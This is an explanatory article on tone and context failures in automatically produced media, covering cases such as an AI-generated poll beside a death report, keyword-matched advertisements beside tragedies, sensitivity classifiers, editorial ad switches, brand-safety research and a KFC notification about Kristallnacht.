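# Failures of tone and context in automatically produced media

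## What counts as a failure of tone or context

A failure of tone or context is a media item that does not suit its audience, occasion or surroundings, even if it is accurate. Examples include a breezy headline over a report of a stabbing and a holiday advertisement beside news of a drowning. Editors and broadcasters have long made such mistakes and have rules against them. Automation adds new ways to make them, because a system can write a text, pick an advertisement, fill in a greeting or choose what a person sees next without anyone checking the result first.

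In October 2023, Microsoft Start, a news aggregator, showed an AI-generated poll beside a Guardian article about the death of a young woman at a school in Australia. Readers could vote on what they thought had caused her death. According to Axios' *Microsoft launches probe after AI poll on woman's death sparks blowback*, Microsoft removed the poll and conceded that it "should not have appeared alongside an article of this nature".

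The poll was inappropriate where it appeared, which is a separate fault from being false or unsafe. As a question, it asserted nothing that could be false. It also contained no abuse or dangerous instructions, so it was not unsafe in the sense that content filters usually give the word. Beside a chapter of a detective novel, the same question would have been a harmless game. The BBC distinguished tone from truth in *Section 11 War*, an older part of its editorial guidelines: "The tone of our reporting is as important as its reliability." It gave the reason that some of the audience will have relatives or friends in the events. In the same passage, the BBC told its journalists not to sanitise what had happened, so an appropriate tone need not be gentle, and a soothing account of a massacre would also be a failure.

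### Register, and what readers infer

Register is the level of seriousness, formality and warmth at which someone speaks or writes. Linguists relate it to the subject, the relationship between the people involved and the channel. A doctor telling a family about a death, a police spokesman announcing it and a friend passing it on by text message will choose different words, and each would sound wrong in the others' place. Registers blend into one another. A fault of register can occur within a single item, as when an exclamation mark follows a casualty figure.

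Other faults don't lie in any single item. Explaining them requires some pragmatics, the study of what people convey by an utterance in context, beyond its literal meaning. In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher H. P. Grice (1975) observed that talk does not normally consist of "disconnected remarks". People assume that others are cooperating, and so saying something true, relevant, clear and of about the right length. When a remark seems to fall short, the hearer looks for a further thought that would make sense of it and attributes it to the speaker. Grice called this unspoken message an implicature.

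In one of Grice's examples, two people are discussing a man called Smith. One says that Smith doesn't seem to have a girlfriend these days, and the other replies that he has been paying a lot of visits to New York lately. The hearer now suspects that Smith has a girlfriend in New York, because otherwise the reply would be irrelevant. The reply suggests this only because of the remark before it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives an even plainer example. "I have to work" is a refusal if the question was about going to a party, and a statement of plans if the question was what the speaker is doing today.

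In another of the examples, someone at a genteel tea party calls Mrs. X an old bag. After an appalled silence, a second guest says that the weather has been delightful this summer. The remark is innocent in itself, but by making it at that moment the guest conveys that the previous remark does not deserve discussion. A cheerful item straight after a report of a death can be read the same way.

Grice was writing about conversation, but he thought his maxims had counterparts outside it. For example, someone mixing a cake expects a helper to hand over what is needed now, not an oven cloth that will be useful later. Readers seem to have a similar expectation of a page under a newspaper's name. Axios reported that in the comments under the Microsoft poll, readers attacked the Guardian and the article's author, believing they were responsible.

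Strictly speaking, an automatic pairing carries no implicature, because Grice's definition requires a speaker who expects the hearer to work out the unspoken thought, and here nobody had the thought. Readers make the inference anyway and imagine an author who does not exist, or blame whoever is named nearby, so two items side by side can seem to carry a message that no one wrote. That message may remain vague. Grice allowed that an implicature can be an open list of possible explanations, and one reader of a badly placed advertisement may see contempt in it where another sees greed.

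According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, principles like Grice's can clash, and they predict some implicatures that hearers do not draw. Grice found the questions about relevance "exceedingly difficult" and left maxims of politeness outside his main scheme. So his theory explains why a pair can mean something that neither half does, but it does not explain which meanings will hurt, since that depends on what a community regards as proper.

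### Appropriateness and its dependence on context

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, give a general account of appropriateness. They define it as something that guides what individuals do by prescribing and forbidding conduct, dress, speech or behaviour. By extension, a media item is appropriate when it suits its audience, occasion and surroundings.

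Leibo and colleagues distinguish three kinds of context: the situation, the role of the person acting, and the culture. The situation makes it inappropriate to raise a difficult topic with somebody who is frightened or in pain. Role matters when a man jokes critically about his own father and a friend agrees too heartily. The friend has broken a norm, though both have voiced the same opinion. Culture affects even the colour people wear to a funeral. The political scientists March and Olsen supply a procedure for deciding what to do, in which a person asks what kind of situation this is, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation. An editor choosing what to print beside a death notice could answer these questions in a second, probably without noticing them. Leibo and colleagues hold that people usually act appropriately by habit and recognise violations quickly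 and involuntarily.

On this account, norms rest on patterns of approval and disapproval that are conventional across a community of strangers. Some norms are explicit, such as laws and proverbs. Others are implicit, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. People agree on instances of an implicit norm but could not state the rule in any standard form. A programmer can therefore turn an explicit norm into a list of forbidden words far more easily than an implicit one.

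Leibo and colleagues also argue against a single standard for all AI systems. They imagine two apps on one phone, "Tech Support" and "Comedy Writing Assistant", that run on the same language model (software that writes text by predicting it) and have identical capabilities. A joke that is welcome in the comedy app is out of place in the tech support app, because the user accepts an app's norms by opening it. Their larger theory includes a contestable model of how the brain completes patterns, but their point about context doesn't depend on it.

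A standard of appropriateness can be arbitrary and still binding. The main objection to such standards is that taste varies, so calling something "inappropriate" reports only the speaker's feelings. Leibo and colleagues concede that people disagree about how a chatbot should speak, and that the same person wants different things from it at different times. They also call appropriateness arbitrary, because a behaviour would stop being inappropriate if people stopped treating it that way. But using a slur is serious even though it is an accident of history that this particular word became one, and no individual can change the convention alone.

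Wide agreement is also possible despite this variation. Leibo and colleagues cite work by Awad and colleagues (2018), who collected more than 40 million decisions from people around the world about whom a driverless car should spare. People generally preferred to save humans over animals and more lives over fewer, though the strength of these preferences differed between cultures. These were life-and-death dilemmas, so the findings apply to tone only by analogy. The Microsoft poll is more direct evidence, though it is only one case. The Guardian and Microsoft disagreed about payment for journalism and the use of AI on it, but both called the poll inappropriate.

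An item counts as a failure of tone or context if nearly everyone in its audience would reject it. This test doesn't require a taste common to all humanity, and Leibo and colleagues doubt that a shared moral core exists. British broadcasting regulation works in roughly this way. Ofcom's *Section two* (2021), the part of the national regulator's code on harm and offence, requires broadcasters to apply "generally accepted standards" and to be able to justify offensive material by its context. The BBC's *Harm and Offence*, from its current editorial guidelines, adds that these standards evolve and that research should inform them. Human raters disagree about the many items that fall between the clear cases, so a confident verdict on one of these, whether from a person or from software, deserves suspicion.

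### Why checking each item is not enough

A little notation makes the problem of placement exact. Let *x* and *y* be two items and let *c* be the audience and occasion. Write A(*x*, *c*) = 1 if *x* alone is appropriate for *c*, and 0 if it is not; write A(*x*, *y*, *c*) for the two together, in that order. A juxtaposition failure is then a case where

A(*x*, *c*) = 1 and A(*y*, *c*) = 1, but A(*x*, *y*, *c*) = 0.

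Two items that are each unobjectionable can clash when they appear together. An example is a sober report of a climber's fatal fall beside an advertisement for climbing boots with a jaunty slogan about living on the edge. The report would be fine beside an appeal for a mountain rescue charity, as would the advertisement beside a feature for first-time hikers.

A system might pass or fail each item separately and approve a pair when both items pass. It must pass the report to allow the rescue appeal beside it, and pass the boots to allow them beside the hiking feature. It then also approves the boots beside the report, which is the one pair it should have stopped. Judging single items more accurately cannot help, because both judgments were already correct. The system can avoid the clash only by failing the report or the boots outright, which also blocks a harmless pair. Sometimes that loss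 is worth accepting. The code that Britain's advertising regulator, the ASA, applies to broadcasters warns that a tragic news item could "completely transform the context" of an advertisement with an apparent connection to it, and that suspending the advertisement may be better than moving it.

The argument applies to bare verdicts but not to richer labels. Clearcast, which clears television advertisements in Britain before broadcast, explains in *NOG 32. Scheduling* that it will attach notes such as "this ad features an earthquake sequence" when world events make them relevant. Whoever writes the note need look only at the advertisement. The note becomes useful when a scheduler compares it with the day's news, which a checker of single items does not do. Under rule 32.1 of the ASA code, broadcasters must have systems that can identify and avoid "unsuitable juxtapositions", which in effect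 requires them to evaluate A(*x*, *y*, *c*).

Doing so for everything takes a lot of work. Checking a thousand stories and a thousand advertisements separately takes two thousand checks, but checking every possible pair takes a million, and more if the checks also consider who is looking and when. Order also matters, at least in sound. If the guest at the tea party had praised the weather before the insult, the remark would have conveyed nothing.

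The context, *c*, can change while the item stays the same, so an item that was acceptable one day can fail the next. Ofcom counts as context the service, the time of broadcast, the programmes before and after, what the audience is likely to expect, and the effect on people who come across the material unawares. The BBC includes anniversaries of major events, and advises staff to review material already scheduled after a tragedy occurs. These definitions developed around a schedule that everyone shared, but a feed can surround the same item with different material for each person. Ofcom has proposed adapting the meaning of "context" for the BBC's online material.

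### Five steps from selection to publication

All automatically produced items go through roughly the same steps. A system *selects* material, such as a story, a photograph, a song or an advertisement. It may *generate* something new by filling a gap in fixed wording (a template) or by having a model write. It *combines* the result with other items on a page, in a feed or in a running order. A person or a program may then *check* it before the system *publishes* it. Systems differ in which steps are most vulnerable to failure.

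| Kind of system | Steps most at risk | How the failure arises |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement matching | Select, combine | The advertisement shares a subject with the story, and that subject is the disaster |
| Automatic templates | Generate, combine | Cheerful fixed wording or decoration closes around a name, date or picture that needs another register |
| Recommenders | Select, combine | A ranking built on past behaviour or likely clicks brings up an item that no longer suits the person's circumstances |
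| AI-written news features | Generate, combine | A model writes in the wrong register, or a platform attaches a passable text to the wrong story |
| AI agents running a channel | All five | One model chooses, writes, orders and releases the items, with no separate check |

In every row, the check was missing or did not catch the fault; otherwise the item would not have reached the audience. An adequate check can also come too early. If a disaster happens between checking and publishing, the item appears in circumstances that no one considered. One chain's output can also become another's material. The Guardian published an article, *x*, and Microsoft's platform then used *x* as its material and added *y*. However carefully the newspaper's editors had read their own page, they could not have checked *x* and *y* together, because *y* was added after *x* was published.

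Satirists produce clashes of this kind on purpose. A cartoonist may set a luxury advertisement against a famine, and an advertising system may do the same by accident, with results that look identical. In Grice's example of irony, a man whose friend has betrayed him says "X is a fine friend". The irony works because he and his listeners all know that he does not believe it, and he expects them to see that he is openly saying something false. A satirist likewise chooses the clash and expects the audience to recognise the choice, whereas nobody chose the accidental pairing, though readers may imagine that someone did.

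Satire and accident can look the same, so nobody can tell them apart from *x* and *y* alone. The context *c* has to include the type of outlet and what its audience came for. Intention does not excuse everything, because a deliberate joke can still reach people who were not expecting it. When a language model writes the joke, the intention that matters is that of the person who asked for comedy or set up the system to provide it. Someone reading about a death in the news has not agreed to be joked with, unlike the user who opens the comedy app imagined by Leibo and colleagues.

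## Advertisements matched to a story by its subject

Contextual advertising means choosing an advertisement by the content of the page or programme around it. *Towards Building a New Age Commercial Contextual Advertising System* gives the harmless example of someone reading about pizza and seeing an offer from a local pizzeria. News pages are harder because the subject of a story is often a disaster. An airline has good reason to advertise beside an article about cheap flights but to avoid one about a crash, even though the two articles share many words.

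### What happens as a page loads

As a news page loads, its code requests an advertisement from an advertising platform, a company that connects websites with advertisers. For a contextual placement, which matches the advertisement to the page's content, the platform's software first has to identify the page's subject. *If You Liked the Web Page, You'll Love the Ad* (Tedeschi, 2003) described how Google and its competitor Overture did this for some of the first publishers to try it. The software scanned the page for words and phrases, inferred a topic, and searched a database of tens of thousands of advertisers for a relevant text advertisement. Newer systems also sort pages into categories from a standard list. Software from Sirdata, a data company, returns such categories for a web page and can identify coverage of a terrorist attack or a plane crash.

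Advertisers then compete for the space. In Google's early system, they had already bid for phrases such as "Norfolk Virginia golf courses", and those bids could be used to choose advertisements for a page with the golf forecast for Norfolk. Much of the trade is now programmatic, meaning that software buys and places advertisements by automatic auction, usually as the page loads. Publishers can refuse certain advertisers, advertisers can refuse pages with certain words or categories, and filters remove bids that break these rules. The winning advertisement appears a fraction of a second after the request.

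Usually nobody sees the finished page before the reader does. The publisher knows the article but not which advertisement a particular reader will see. The advertiser knows its picture and slogan, but may know the page only as a web address with some categories attached. The platform holds data about both, but its software compares words, categories and prices and does not assess the impression the two will make together. In an interview for *Your tragedy, their ad* (Bose, 2025), Sandeep Goyal, who runs the Indian agency Rediffusion, described the bidding machine as "impervious to the ad environment".

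Advertisers often don't find out afterwards either. *The Role of Advertisers and Platforms in Monetizing Misinformation* (2023) reports a survey of senior managers and executives, 80% of whom believed that their company's advertisements did not appear on misinformation sites. Of the respondents' companies that could be found in the researchers' advertising data, about 81% had advertisements on such sites. The survey was not about tragedies, but managers who don't know which sites carry their company's advertisements can hardly know which stories the advertisements appear beside.

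### The matching calculation

Cosine similarity is a common way to match two texts. The software counts how often each word appears in each text, multiplies the two counts for every word the texts share, and adds up the products. It then divides the total by the length of each list of counts, where length means the square root of the sum of the squared counts. The result runs from 0, for texts with no words in common, to 1, for texts that use the same words in the same proportions.

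As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a news page *p* contains "suitcase" three times, "police" twice and "body" twice. A luggage advertisement *a* contains "suitcase" twice and "travel" once. Then

cos(*p*, *a*) = (3 × 2) / (√(3² + 2² + 2²) × √(2² + 1²)) = 6 / (√17 × √5) ≈ 0.65.

A garden furniture advertisement that shares no words with the page scores 0, so if the bids are equal, the luggage advertisement wins. A human reader can tell what kind of story this is from the words "police" and "body". In the calculation, those words only lower the luggage advertisement's score from 0.89 to 0.65, and no number of them could make it negative. Real systems use far longer lists of words and give rare ones extra weight, but a measure of shared subject still includes nothing that counts against a match.

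The obvious fix is to subtract a penalty from the score. For example, if a sensitivity classifier (software that labels content as unsuitable for advertising) gives this page a 0.9 probability of being sensitive, the system subtracts 0.9.

| Advertisement | Similarity alone | Penalty on every advertisement | Penalty only on advertisements that share the story's subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luggage | 0.65 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
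| Garden furniture | 0 | −0.90 | 0 |

If the penalty applies to every advertisement, the luggage still ranks first, and the result changes only if the system also leaves the space empty when no advertisement reaches a minimum score, say 0. If the penalty applies only to advertisements that share the story's subject, the garden furniture wins. This second penalty depends partly on how the advertisement relates to the page, which the system must consider to catch a juxtaposition failure. *Sensitivity-Proof Content Advertising Based on Two-Stage Text Classification* (Peng, Liu and Wang, 2010) proposed a design of this general kind, in which software classifies advertisements, then detects sensitive content, and then applies a policy that combines the two results.

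### Luggage, porches and pest birds

The suitcase example is based on a July 2003 article on the New York Post's website about a murderer who had packed the victim's body parts in a suitcase. According to Tedeschi, Google's system supplied an advertisement for a luggage dealer. A spokeswoman for the newspaper said that it was working with Google and removing inappropriate advertisements case by case. Susan Wojcicki, then Google's director of product management, said the company was refining its technology to recognise places where marketers would not want to appear. An executive at Overture, which sold a rival service, argued that "technology will never do the job of a human".

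The story soon changed as it was retold. In December 2003, *Limitations to Keyword Targeted Advertising* (Schwimmer, 2003) quoted a later New York Times article that was probably about the same incident. In that article, several luggage stores had advertised, and the murderer had carried away "victims" in the plural.

An earlier case dates from the end of June 2003, when Holovaty (2003) was reading the Chicago Sun-Times's account of a porch collapse that had killed someone he knew. Under the story were text advertisements for a stair company and for deckrailings.com, and reloading the page produced more, including a list of summer home repairs. Holovaty inferred a sales pitch that was, in effect, "Do you want to prevent this from happening to you?" Grice's theory predicts this inference. A commenter on Holovaty's post had seen advertisements for bird control products on an obituary of a conservationist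 who wrote bird guides.

Matching by words can also pick up the wrong sense of a subject. Poynter (2006) reported a complaint to the ombudsman of El País about a story on traffickers who were using bigger boats to carry migrants. Google's advertisements beside it offered mortgages for immigrants, boat rentals and services for canoeists.

### Advertisements chosen for the reader

An advertisement can be a distasteful match for a story about a disaster even if no software compared the two. The main alternative to contextual placement is audience targeting, in which the system chooses an advertisement using data about the person, such as past searches and purchases, regardless of the page they are viewing. *Bid Optimizing Inventory Scoring*, a paper on the methods of the advertising company m6d, explains that publishers and marketers tend to deal directly when the link between content and product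 is obvious, so few such opportunities reach the auctions. Most products have no obvious link to particular content, so m6d collected browsing histories and used machine learning to rank browsers by their likely interest. Audience targeting can also hurt people when no news story is involved, such as when a parent keeps seeing advertisements for baby products after a stillbirth.

Coverage of the missing Malaysian airliner in March 2014 shows how hard it can be to tell subject matching from audience targeting. In *Why Machines Can't Totally Replace Humanity*, Adams (2014), then deputy head of media at a British agency, described seeing large airline advertisements beside the story on a major newspaper's website. Although this looks like subject matching, Adams blamed behavioural targeting, another term for audience targeting, because the advertisements kept reappearing. But they reappeared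 in related articles, which would also have matched by subject, so the observation fits both explanations. A better test would be to open the same story in a browser with no history, and then an unrelated story in the original browser.

The cause of the Citibank case is equally unclear. Marketing-Interactive's *LOOK Citibank digital ad placement gone wrong* described an article in People about a woman honouring her husband, who had died on a snowy mountain in Argentina. A Citibank advertisement below the article showed two people with skis and promised "extraordinary travel moments together". Software could have matched the advertisement to the snow and travel in the story, or to a reader who had been looking at holidays. The Marketing-Interactive article also lists a 2014 Emirates advertisement about sleeping "ridiculously well" in business class, which appeared beside a story about a plane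 with 18 people dead.

Subject matching explains very little of the advertisement placement reported in India in 2025. *Context collapse* (Bose, 2025) reports that YouTube news videos covering the terrorist attack at Pahalgam, a resort town in Kashmir, carried advertisements for grocery deliveries, pizza, health food, astrology and the travel company Goibibo. The Goibibo advertisement might have been matched to a story from a resort, but the others have nothing to do with terrorism and suggest targeting by audience or very broad buying. One advertising executive told Bose that someone who has searched for skincare will keep seeing skincare advertisements whatever they watch next. On Facebook, an advertisement for the ticket seller BookMyShow appeared beneath a user's post mourning the sudden death of an influencer, Misha Agarwal.

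None of the companies accepted responsibility in their replies. YouTube said that its guidelines allow advertising on journalistic reports of sensitive events, and that advertisers have controls to avoid them. Niyo, a financial company whose advertisements had also appeared, said that it had brand-safety protocols but that the platforms' automated systems ultimately determine where advertisements appear. BookMyShow said that personalised platforms may occasionally show its advertisements in the same session as sensitive content.

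Other matches happen by chance. The Straits Times once printed an advertisement for discounted suitcases next to a report headed "Man leads cops to girl's body in suitcase", as Marketing-Interactive's *[LOOK] The worst place to advertise suitcases* recorded. This was in print, where no software matches advertisements to a story's words as someone reads it. With enough advertisements and enough bad news, some unfortunate pairs will appear together, and people notice and photograph the striking ones. A collection of screenshots is therefore weak evidence of how often subject matching is to blame.

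The two failures need different remedies. A penalty on shared subjects would have blocked the luggage dealer's advertisement in New York but not the pizza advertisement in India, because pizza and terrorism share no subject. Any cheerful advertisement would have been wrong on the Indian page, so only a rule about the page itself could have prevented that failure.

### Classifiers and the decision to show nothing

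Microsoft researchers worked on such a rule early. *Sensitive webpage classification for content advertising* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2007) describes classifiers that judged whole pages. *Learning from Multi-topic Web Documents for Contextual Advertisement* (Zhang, Surendran and colleagues, 2008) reused the earlier paper's two thousand web pages, which human annotators had labelled as sensitive or not. The sensitive pages were roughly those about war, crime, disaster and terrorism.

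Zhang and colleagues were trying to solve a particular problem with news pages, where a few lines about an accident may sit among unrelated items. A label for the whole page doesn't reveal which lines earned it, so a classifier trained on whole pages may learn that the navigation menu is sensitive too. Their method splits each page into blocks and guesses a label for each. It then checks whether the guesses imply the right label for the whole page, and in the next round gives more weight to the blocks behind the mistakes. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the estimated probabilities that each block is sensitive, the probability for the page is

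*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…

The page probability is the chance that at least one block is sensitive, assuming the blocks are independent. This makes long pages look risky, since ten blocks with a probability of 0.05 each give a page probability of about 0.40.

The researchers measured how often the classifier ranked a randomly chosen sensitive page above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would score 0.5. A simple decision tree, which sorts pages by a series of yes-or-no questions about their words, scored 0.555. Combining thirty such trees raised the score to 0.680, and the block method raised it to 0.736. With Naive Bayes, a classifier that weighs each word separately, the block method scored 0.739, barely above the 0.732 of the ordinary combined version. The best of these 2008 systems therefore put about a quarter of such pairs in the wrong order.

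The combined trees used about 700 words, while Naive Bayes had a vocabulary of about 20,000. When the researchers limited Naive Bayes to the words the trees used, its score dropped to 0.64. Much of the evidence that a page is about something terrible seems to lie in words that few people would think to include in a list of forbidden words.

The classifier also had only one label, "sensitive", for everything from war to car accidents, so it could not show which pages a particular advertiser would most want to avoid. Zhang and colleagues themselves gave the example of General Motors, which would especially want to keep Chevrolet advertisements away from an accident involving a Chevrolet. A Microsoft patent by Jin, Li and others, *Sensitive webpage content detection* (2011), describes a classifier with several classes, which would at least let different advertisers avoid different subjects.

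Researchers at Yahoo studied when an advertising system should leave a space empty. In *To swing or not to swing*, Broder, Ciaramita and colleagues (2008) compared a simple minimum score with a machine-learning method that examines the whole set of candidate advertisements. They tested both on more than 28,000 judgments by human editors and reported that a system can learn to predict when to advertise. They wanted to avoid irrelevant advertisements, which annoy people and earn nothing. A minimum relevance score would not have blocked the luggage advertisement beside the murder story, because the advertisement was relevant to the story. But the principle that an advertising system may return nothing, unlike a search engine with matching documents, also applies to stories about tragedies.

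### Blocked words and an editor's switch

Advertisers mostly adopted keyword blocklists, which are cruder than either method. These have been the standard tool for brand safety, the industry's term for keeping advertisements away from content that could harm the advertiser. In 2003, a commenter on Holovaty's post suggested such a list, with words like "killed", "fatality" and "paramedics", and proposed deriving it by comparing a hundred stories about tragedies with a hundred others. Holovaty liked the idea for obvious cases but doubted that it would catch subtler ones, and thought that having people check was the best answer.

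A word list blocks advertisements beside some harmless stories. Bose gives the examples of basketball reports, which contain "shot" and "shoot", and reviews of *Emilia Pérez*, a film about a cartel boss. A list also misses a disaster described further down the page if software applies it only to the headline and web address. One refinement is to measure the proportion of blacklisted words. According to Higgins, in *How the New York Times keeps tragedies ad-free*, a Gmail user had worked out around 2010 that the service showed no advertisements beside emails with at least one blacklisted word for every 167 ordinary ones.

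A keyword list also has to be updated as events happen. After the Ethiopian Airlines crash of 2019, the Singaporean broadcaster Mediacorp ran the story beside a Korean Air advertisement and a promotion for its own science fiction show that carried the line "there is a monster in all of us". No permanent list would have included the word "monster". Marketing-Interactive's *Mediacorp pulls ads running alongside plane crash coverage on news sites* quotes the broadcaster's account of its crisis procedure, in which staff identify keywords and tags for every direct or indirect reference to the incident, then review each channel that supplies advertisements.

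The New York Times lets its editors decide when to restrict advertisements on a story. In March 2015, Higgins, an activist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, found a tag labelled "ad_sensitivity" in the code of the paper's report on the Germanwings crash in the French Alps. Its value was "noads", and it changed to "tragedy" when officials confirmed the deaths. Current and former employees told Higgins that "tragedy" was the third and last setting of a manual switch that dated back to at least 2003. In Nieman Lab's *An ad blocker for tragedies* (2015), a Times spokeswoman said that editors set the switch through a field in their publishing software and that the newsroom decides which stories qualify. CNN had a similar control for advertisements before videos, and BuzzFeed had one that removed links to lighter stories.

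The switch avoids the matching problem by removing all advertisements from a story, whether they came from subject matching, audience targeting or a direct sale. The person who sets it has read the story. However, somebody has to remember to use it. The switch already existed in 2014, when the Times's site showed an advertisement of divers using an iPad underwater just above news of the missing Malaysian airliner. Digiday's *Bad Ad Placement of the Day* featured a half-page cruise advertisement that the paper ran next to a story about a crippled cruise ship, weeks after a similar mistake with another cruise line.

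Editors also have to decide when to stop treating a story as a tragedy. Mike Toppo of CNN told Nieman Lab that coverage can go on for days, and wondered whether a studio discussion of flight safety should be treated the same way as footage of the wreckage.

### What blocking costs

Publishers lose income whenever a harmless page is blocked, and advertisers have an incentive to block generously because they can usually buy space elsewhere. The total loss is hard to establish. Bose explains that blocking is difficult to detect because it can happen at several points between advertiser and publisher. AdExchanger reports that advertisers' wariness has hurt news publishers' income but doesn't give a figure. It cites a survey of 301 advertising professionals by the research firm Advertiser Perceptions, in which 41% gave brand safety as a main reason for cutting spending, but this doesn't show how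 many of the avoided pages were harmless.

Advertisers' own checks are often casual. Johnson, Voorhees and Khodakarami interviewed advertising professionals, most of whom worried about ads appearing beside negative content. According to ARF's *Current Issue Summary*, all but two of the companies had some strategy for this, but most of these strategies amounted to occasional audits that nobody was specifically responsible for. A blocklist is attractive to such companies because it needs little attention once written.

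### Whether readers hold it against the advertiser

Blocking makes commercial sense only if readers think worse of a brand they see beside bad news. In the most careful experiments on this question, Grewal, Vana and Stephen (2025, *Brands in Unsafe Places*) randomly assigned American online panellists to see an advertisement beside different kinds of content and then rate the brand from 1 to 7.

| Advertisement | Content beside it | Participants in the experiment | Average rating | Rating in the comparison group |
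|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented clothing brand | Facebook item on vaping and health | 296 | 3.78 | 4.25 (nothing beside it) |
| AT&T | Post about antisemitic behaviour | 299 | 3.90 | 4.80 (post about Hanukkah) |
| Nissan with Disney | Video by a former Ku Klux Klan leader | 351 | 3.70 | 4.58 (no context given) |
| Invented clothing brand | Video about vaping at children's concerts | 397 | 3.42 | 4.15 (video about a coffee shop) |
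| Nissan with Disney | Video by the same Klan leader | 327 | 3.80 | 4.49 (no context given) |
| Nissan with Disney | Sombre video on medical racism and deaths in childbirth | 327 (same experiment) | 4.47 | 4.49 (no context given) |

The AT&T gap is about 0.7 standard deviations, a fairly large effect for a single glance at a screenshot. In the last row, the sombre video lowered people's mood but did not change their opinion of Nissan. In the first Nissan experiment, people who only read about the placement rated the brand almost as low (3.73) as those who saw it. Grewal and colleagues conclude that a bad placement damages trust in the brand, and that contagious sadness does not explain the harm.

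The effect was much smaller outside the laboratory. The researchers compared more than six million tweets about 86 brands from the weeks before and after publicised incidents. Average sentiment, on a scale from −1 to +1, fell by between 0.003 and 0.011, depending on the length of the period. Most of the people tweeting had presumably never seen the placement.

The experiments were less conclusive about blame. In the children's concert experiment, Grewal and colleagues asked how responsible the brand, the website and the algorithm were for where the advertisement appeared. The answers did not differ significantly between people who saw the vaping video and people who saw the coffee shop, even though the first group trusted the brand less.

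*The Role of Advertisers and Platforms in Monetizing Misinformation* tested blame more directly, on a representative sample of Americans. People who learned that a company advertised on misinformation sites switched away from it 225% more than a control group did. The increase was 150% when they also learned that automated platforms play a large part in such placements, and 75% when they learned that other companies did the same. Learning about the platforms' role also made people 36% more likely to sign petitions against them. People therefore still held the advertiser responsible when they knew the platform was involved. However, the companies in this study were funding misinformation, while a company whose advertisement appears beside an accurate report of a death is funding journalism.

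Industry studies disagree, roughly according to who paid for them. Cheq, a company that sells brand-safety tools, surveyed more than 2,000 consumers with partners including BMW. People's intention to associate with a brand fell 2.8-fold when its advertisement appeared near negative content, and many took the placement as a deliberate endorsement, according to Research Live's *Brands hit by ads appearing near negative content* (2018). Stagwell, a marketing group that has argued for advertising in the news, found little difference in a study of 50,000 American adults. The Current reported that average purchase intent was 62% beside news about Trump and 61% beside news about Biden, compared with 62% for entertainment and 64% for sport, though Republicans were somewhat less favourable to some placements. Among the youngest adults, it was 67% beside crime stories and 65% beside stories about the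 conflict in the Middle East, four points below sport, according to Marketing Dive. A British repeat of the study with six advertisements and eight kinds of news also found no harm, according to The Media Leader's *Advertising adjacent to quality news content is brand-safe regardless of topic*.

The Daily Mail, which has an obvious interest in the results, got similar ones from an eye-tracking study of 1,200 American consumers. Digiday reported that it had earlier commissioned a poll of 403 readers. Of these, 86 said a story does not reflect on the advertising beside it, 49 said it does, and another 106 said they appreciated the advertiser for paying for the news.

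These findings are compatible. Readers react against a brand advertised beside a racist's video, but mostly don't mind one advertised beside ordinary reporting of crime or war. Blocking all grim news is therefore hard to justify even on commercial grounds. However, most of these studies paired the news with unrelated advertisements, whereas the cases people remember are close matches, like the luggage and the suitcase. Cheq did include content that was bad for the specific brand, with an airline as its example, but its headline figure covers negative content in general.

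The studies also measure harm to the advertiser, so they can miss a failure of tone that doesn't hurt the brand. The few readers who knew the victim, as Holovaty did, have the strongest claim to a page without a sales pitch, but their distress would barely change an average over a consumer panel.

### Language models and advertisements in chatbots

Contextual matching is attractive again because platforms expect to lose some of their ability to track people across websites. This prompted *Multilingual Taxonomic Web Page Classification for Contextual Targeting at Yahoo* (2022), in which Yahoo researchers used Transformer models, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to sort pages in five languages into categories for advertisers. Such a model uses the surrounding words to interpret each word, so it should largely avoid one of the worst faults of keyword lists, which is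 confusing different senses of a word, such as a basketball shot and a gunshot.

A system that reads the page better can still pair an article with an unsuitable advertisement. A language model could read the two together and judge whether they clash, but checking every possible pair would take a lot of computation. Running the ordinary auction first and having the model check only the winning advertisement would take less.

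In January 2026, OpenAI announced a test of advertisements in ChatGPT and said it would keep them away from sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics. Like the Times's switch, this rule depends on what the advertisement would appear beside, which in ChatGPT is a private conversation. No editor has read the conversation, so software has to make the decision every time.

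A list of topics also leaves out the occasion. A request for a cheap flight to a parent's funeral is about travel, and an airline's offer might even be useful, but the same offer with a slogan about making memories would be cruel. A conversation, unlike an article, can also change after the advertisement appears. A user may spend ten minutes planning a holiday before mentioning that it had been meant for two, by which time an advertisement for a couples' resort is already on the screen.

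## Cheerful templates filled in automatically

A template is wording or decoration that someone prepares in advance with a gap for software to fill later, such as "Happy birthday, ___!" or a border of balloons around whatever photograph a program picks. The result is a single item that seems to come from one author, whereas advertisement matching puts two finished items from different authors side by side. Most results are harmless because the designer of the fixed part, or frame, has a typical filling in mind, and most fillings are typical.

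These templates fail because the rule that fills them in uses something a computer can easily read, such as a date, a string of letters or a count, while the wording around it depends on something else. A birthday greeting, for example, depends on the person being alive, but the rule checks only the date of birth. The template works as long as both conditions hold, so nobody has reason to notice that the rule checks only one of them until the other fails.

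Templates should be easier to check than advertisements. Any advertisement may appear beside any story, but a template has a single frame and needs only one check for each possible filling. A calendar provides at most a few hundred fillings a year, but when the filling can be any user's photograph or any subject in the news, nobody can check them all in advance.

### A calendar and a chicken promotion

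On 9 November 2022, KFC's app in Germany sent users a push notification that began "Gedenktag an die Reichspogromnacht" (day of remembrance of the Reich Pogrom Night) and then invited them to treat themselves to more tender cheese with their crispy chicken (Snopes, 2022). The Reichspogromnacht, known in English as Kristallnacht, was the night in 1938 when Nazi mobs destroyed synagogues and Jewish-owned businesses across Germany. They killed 92 Jews and sent another 30,000 to concentration camps, according to DW's *KFC 'very sorry' for Germany's Reichspogromnacht promotion* (2022).

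Several English reports quoted a translation that opened with "It's memorial day for Kristallnacht!" The German original has a full stop instead of the exclamation mark, and its first sentence was accurate and sober enough for a newspaper's list of anniversaries. The second sentence caused the offence, because readers assume that consecutive sentences in a message are related, and the only apparent relation here was that the anniversary was an occasion for a treat.

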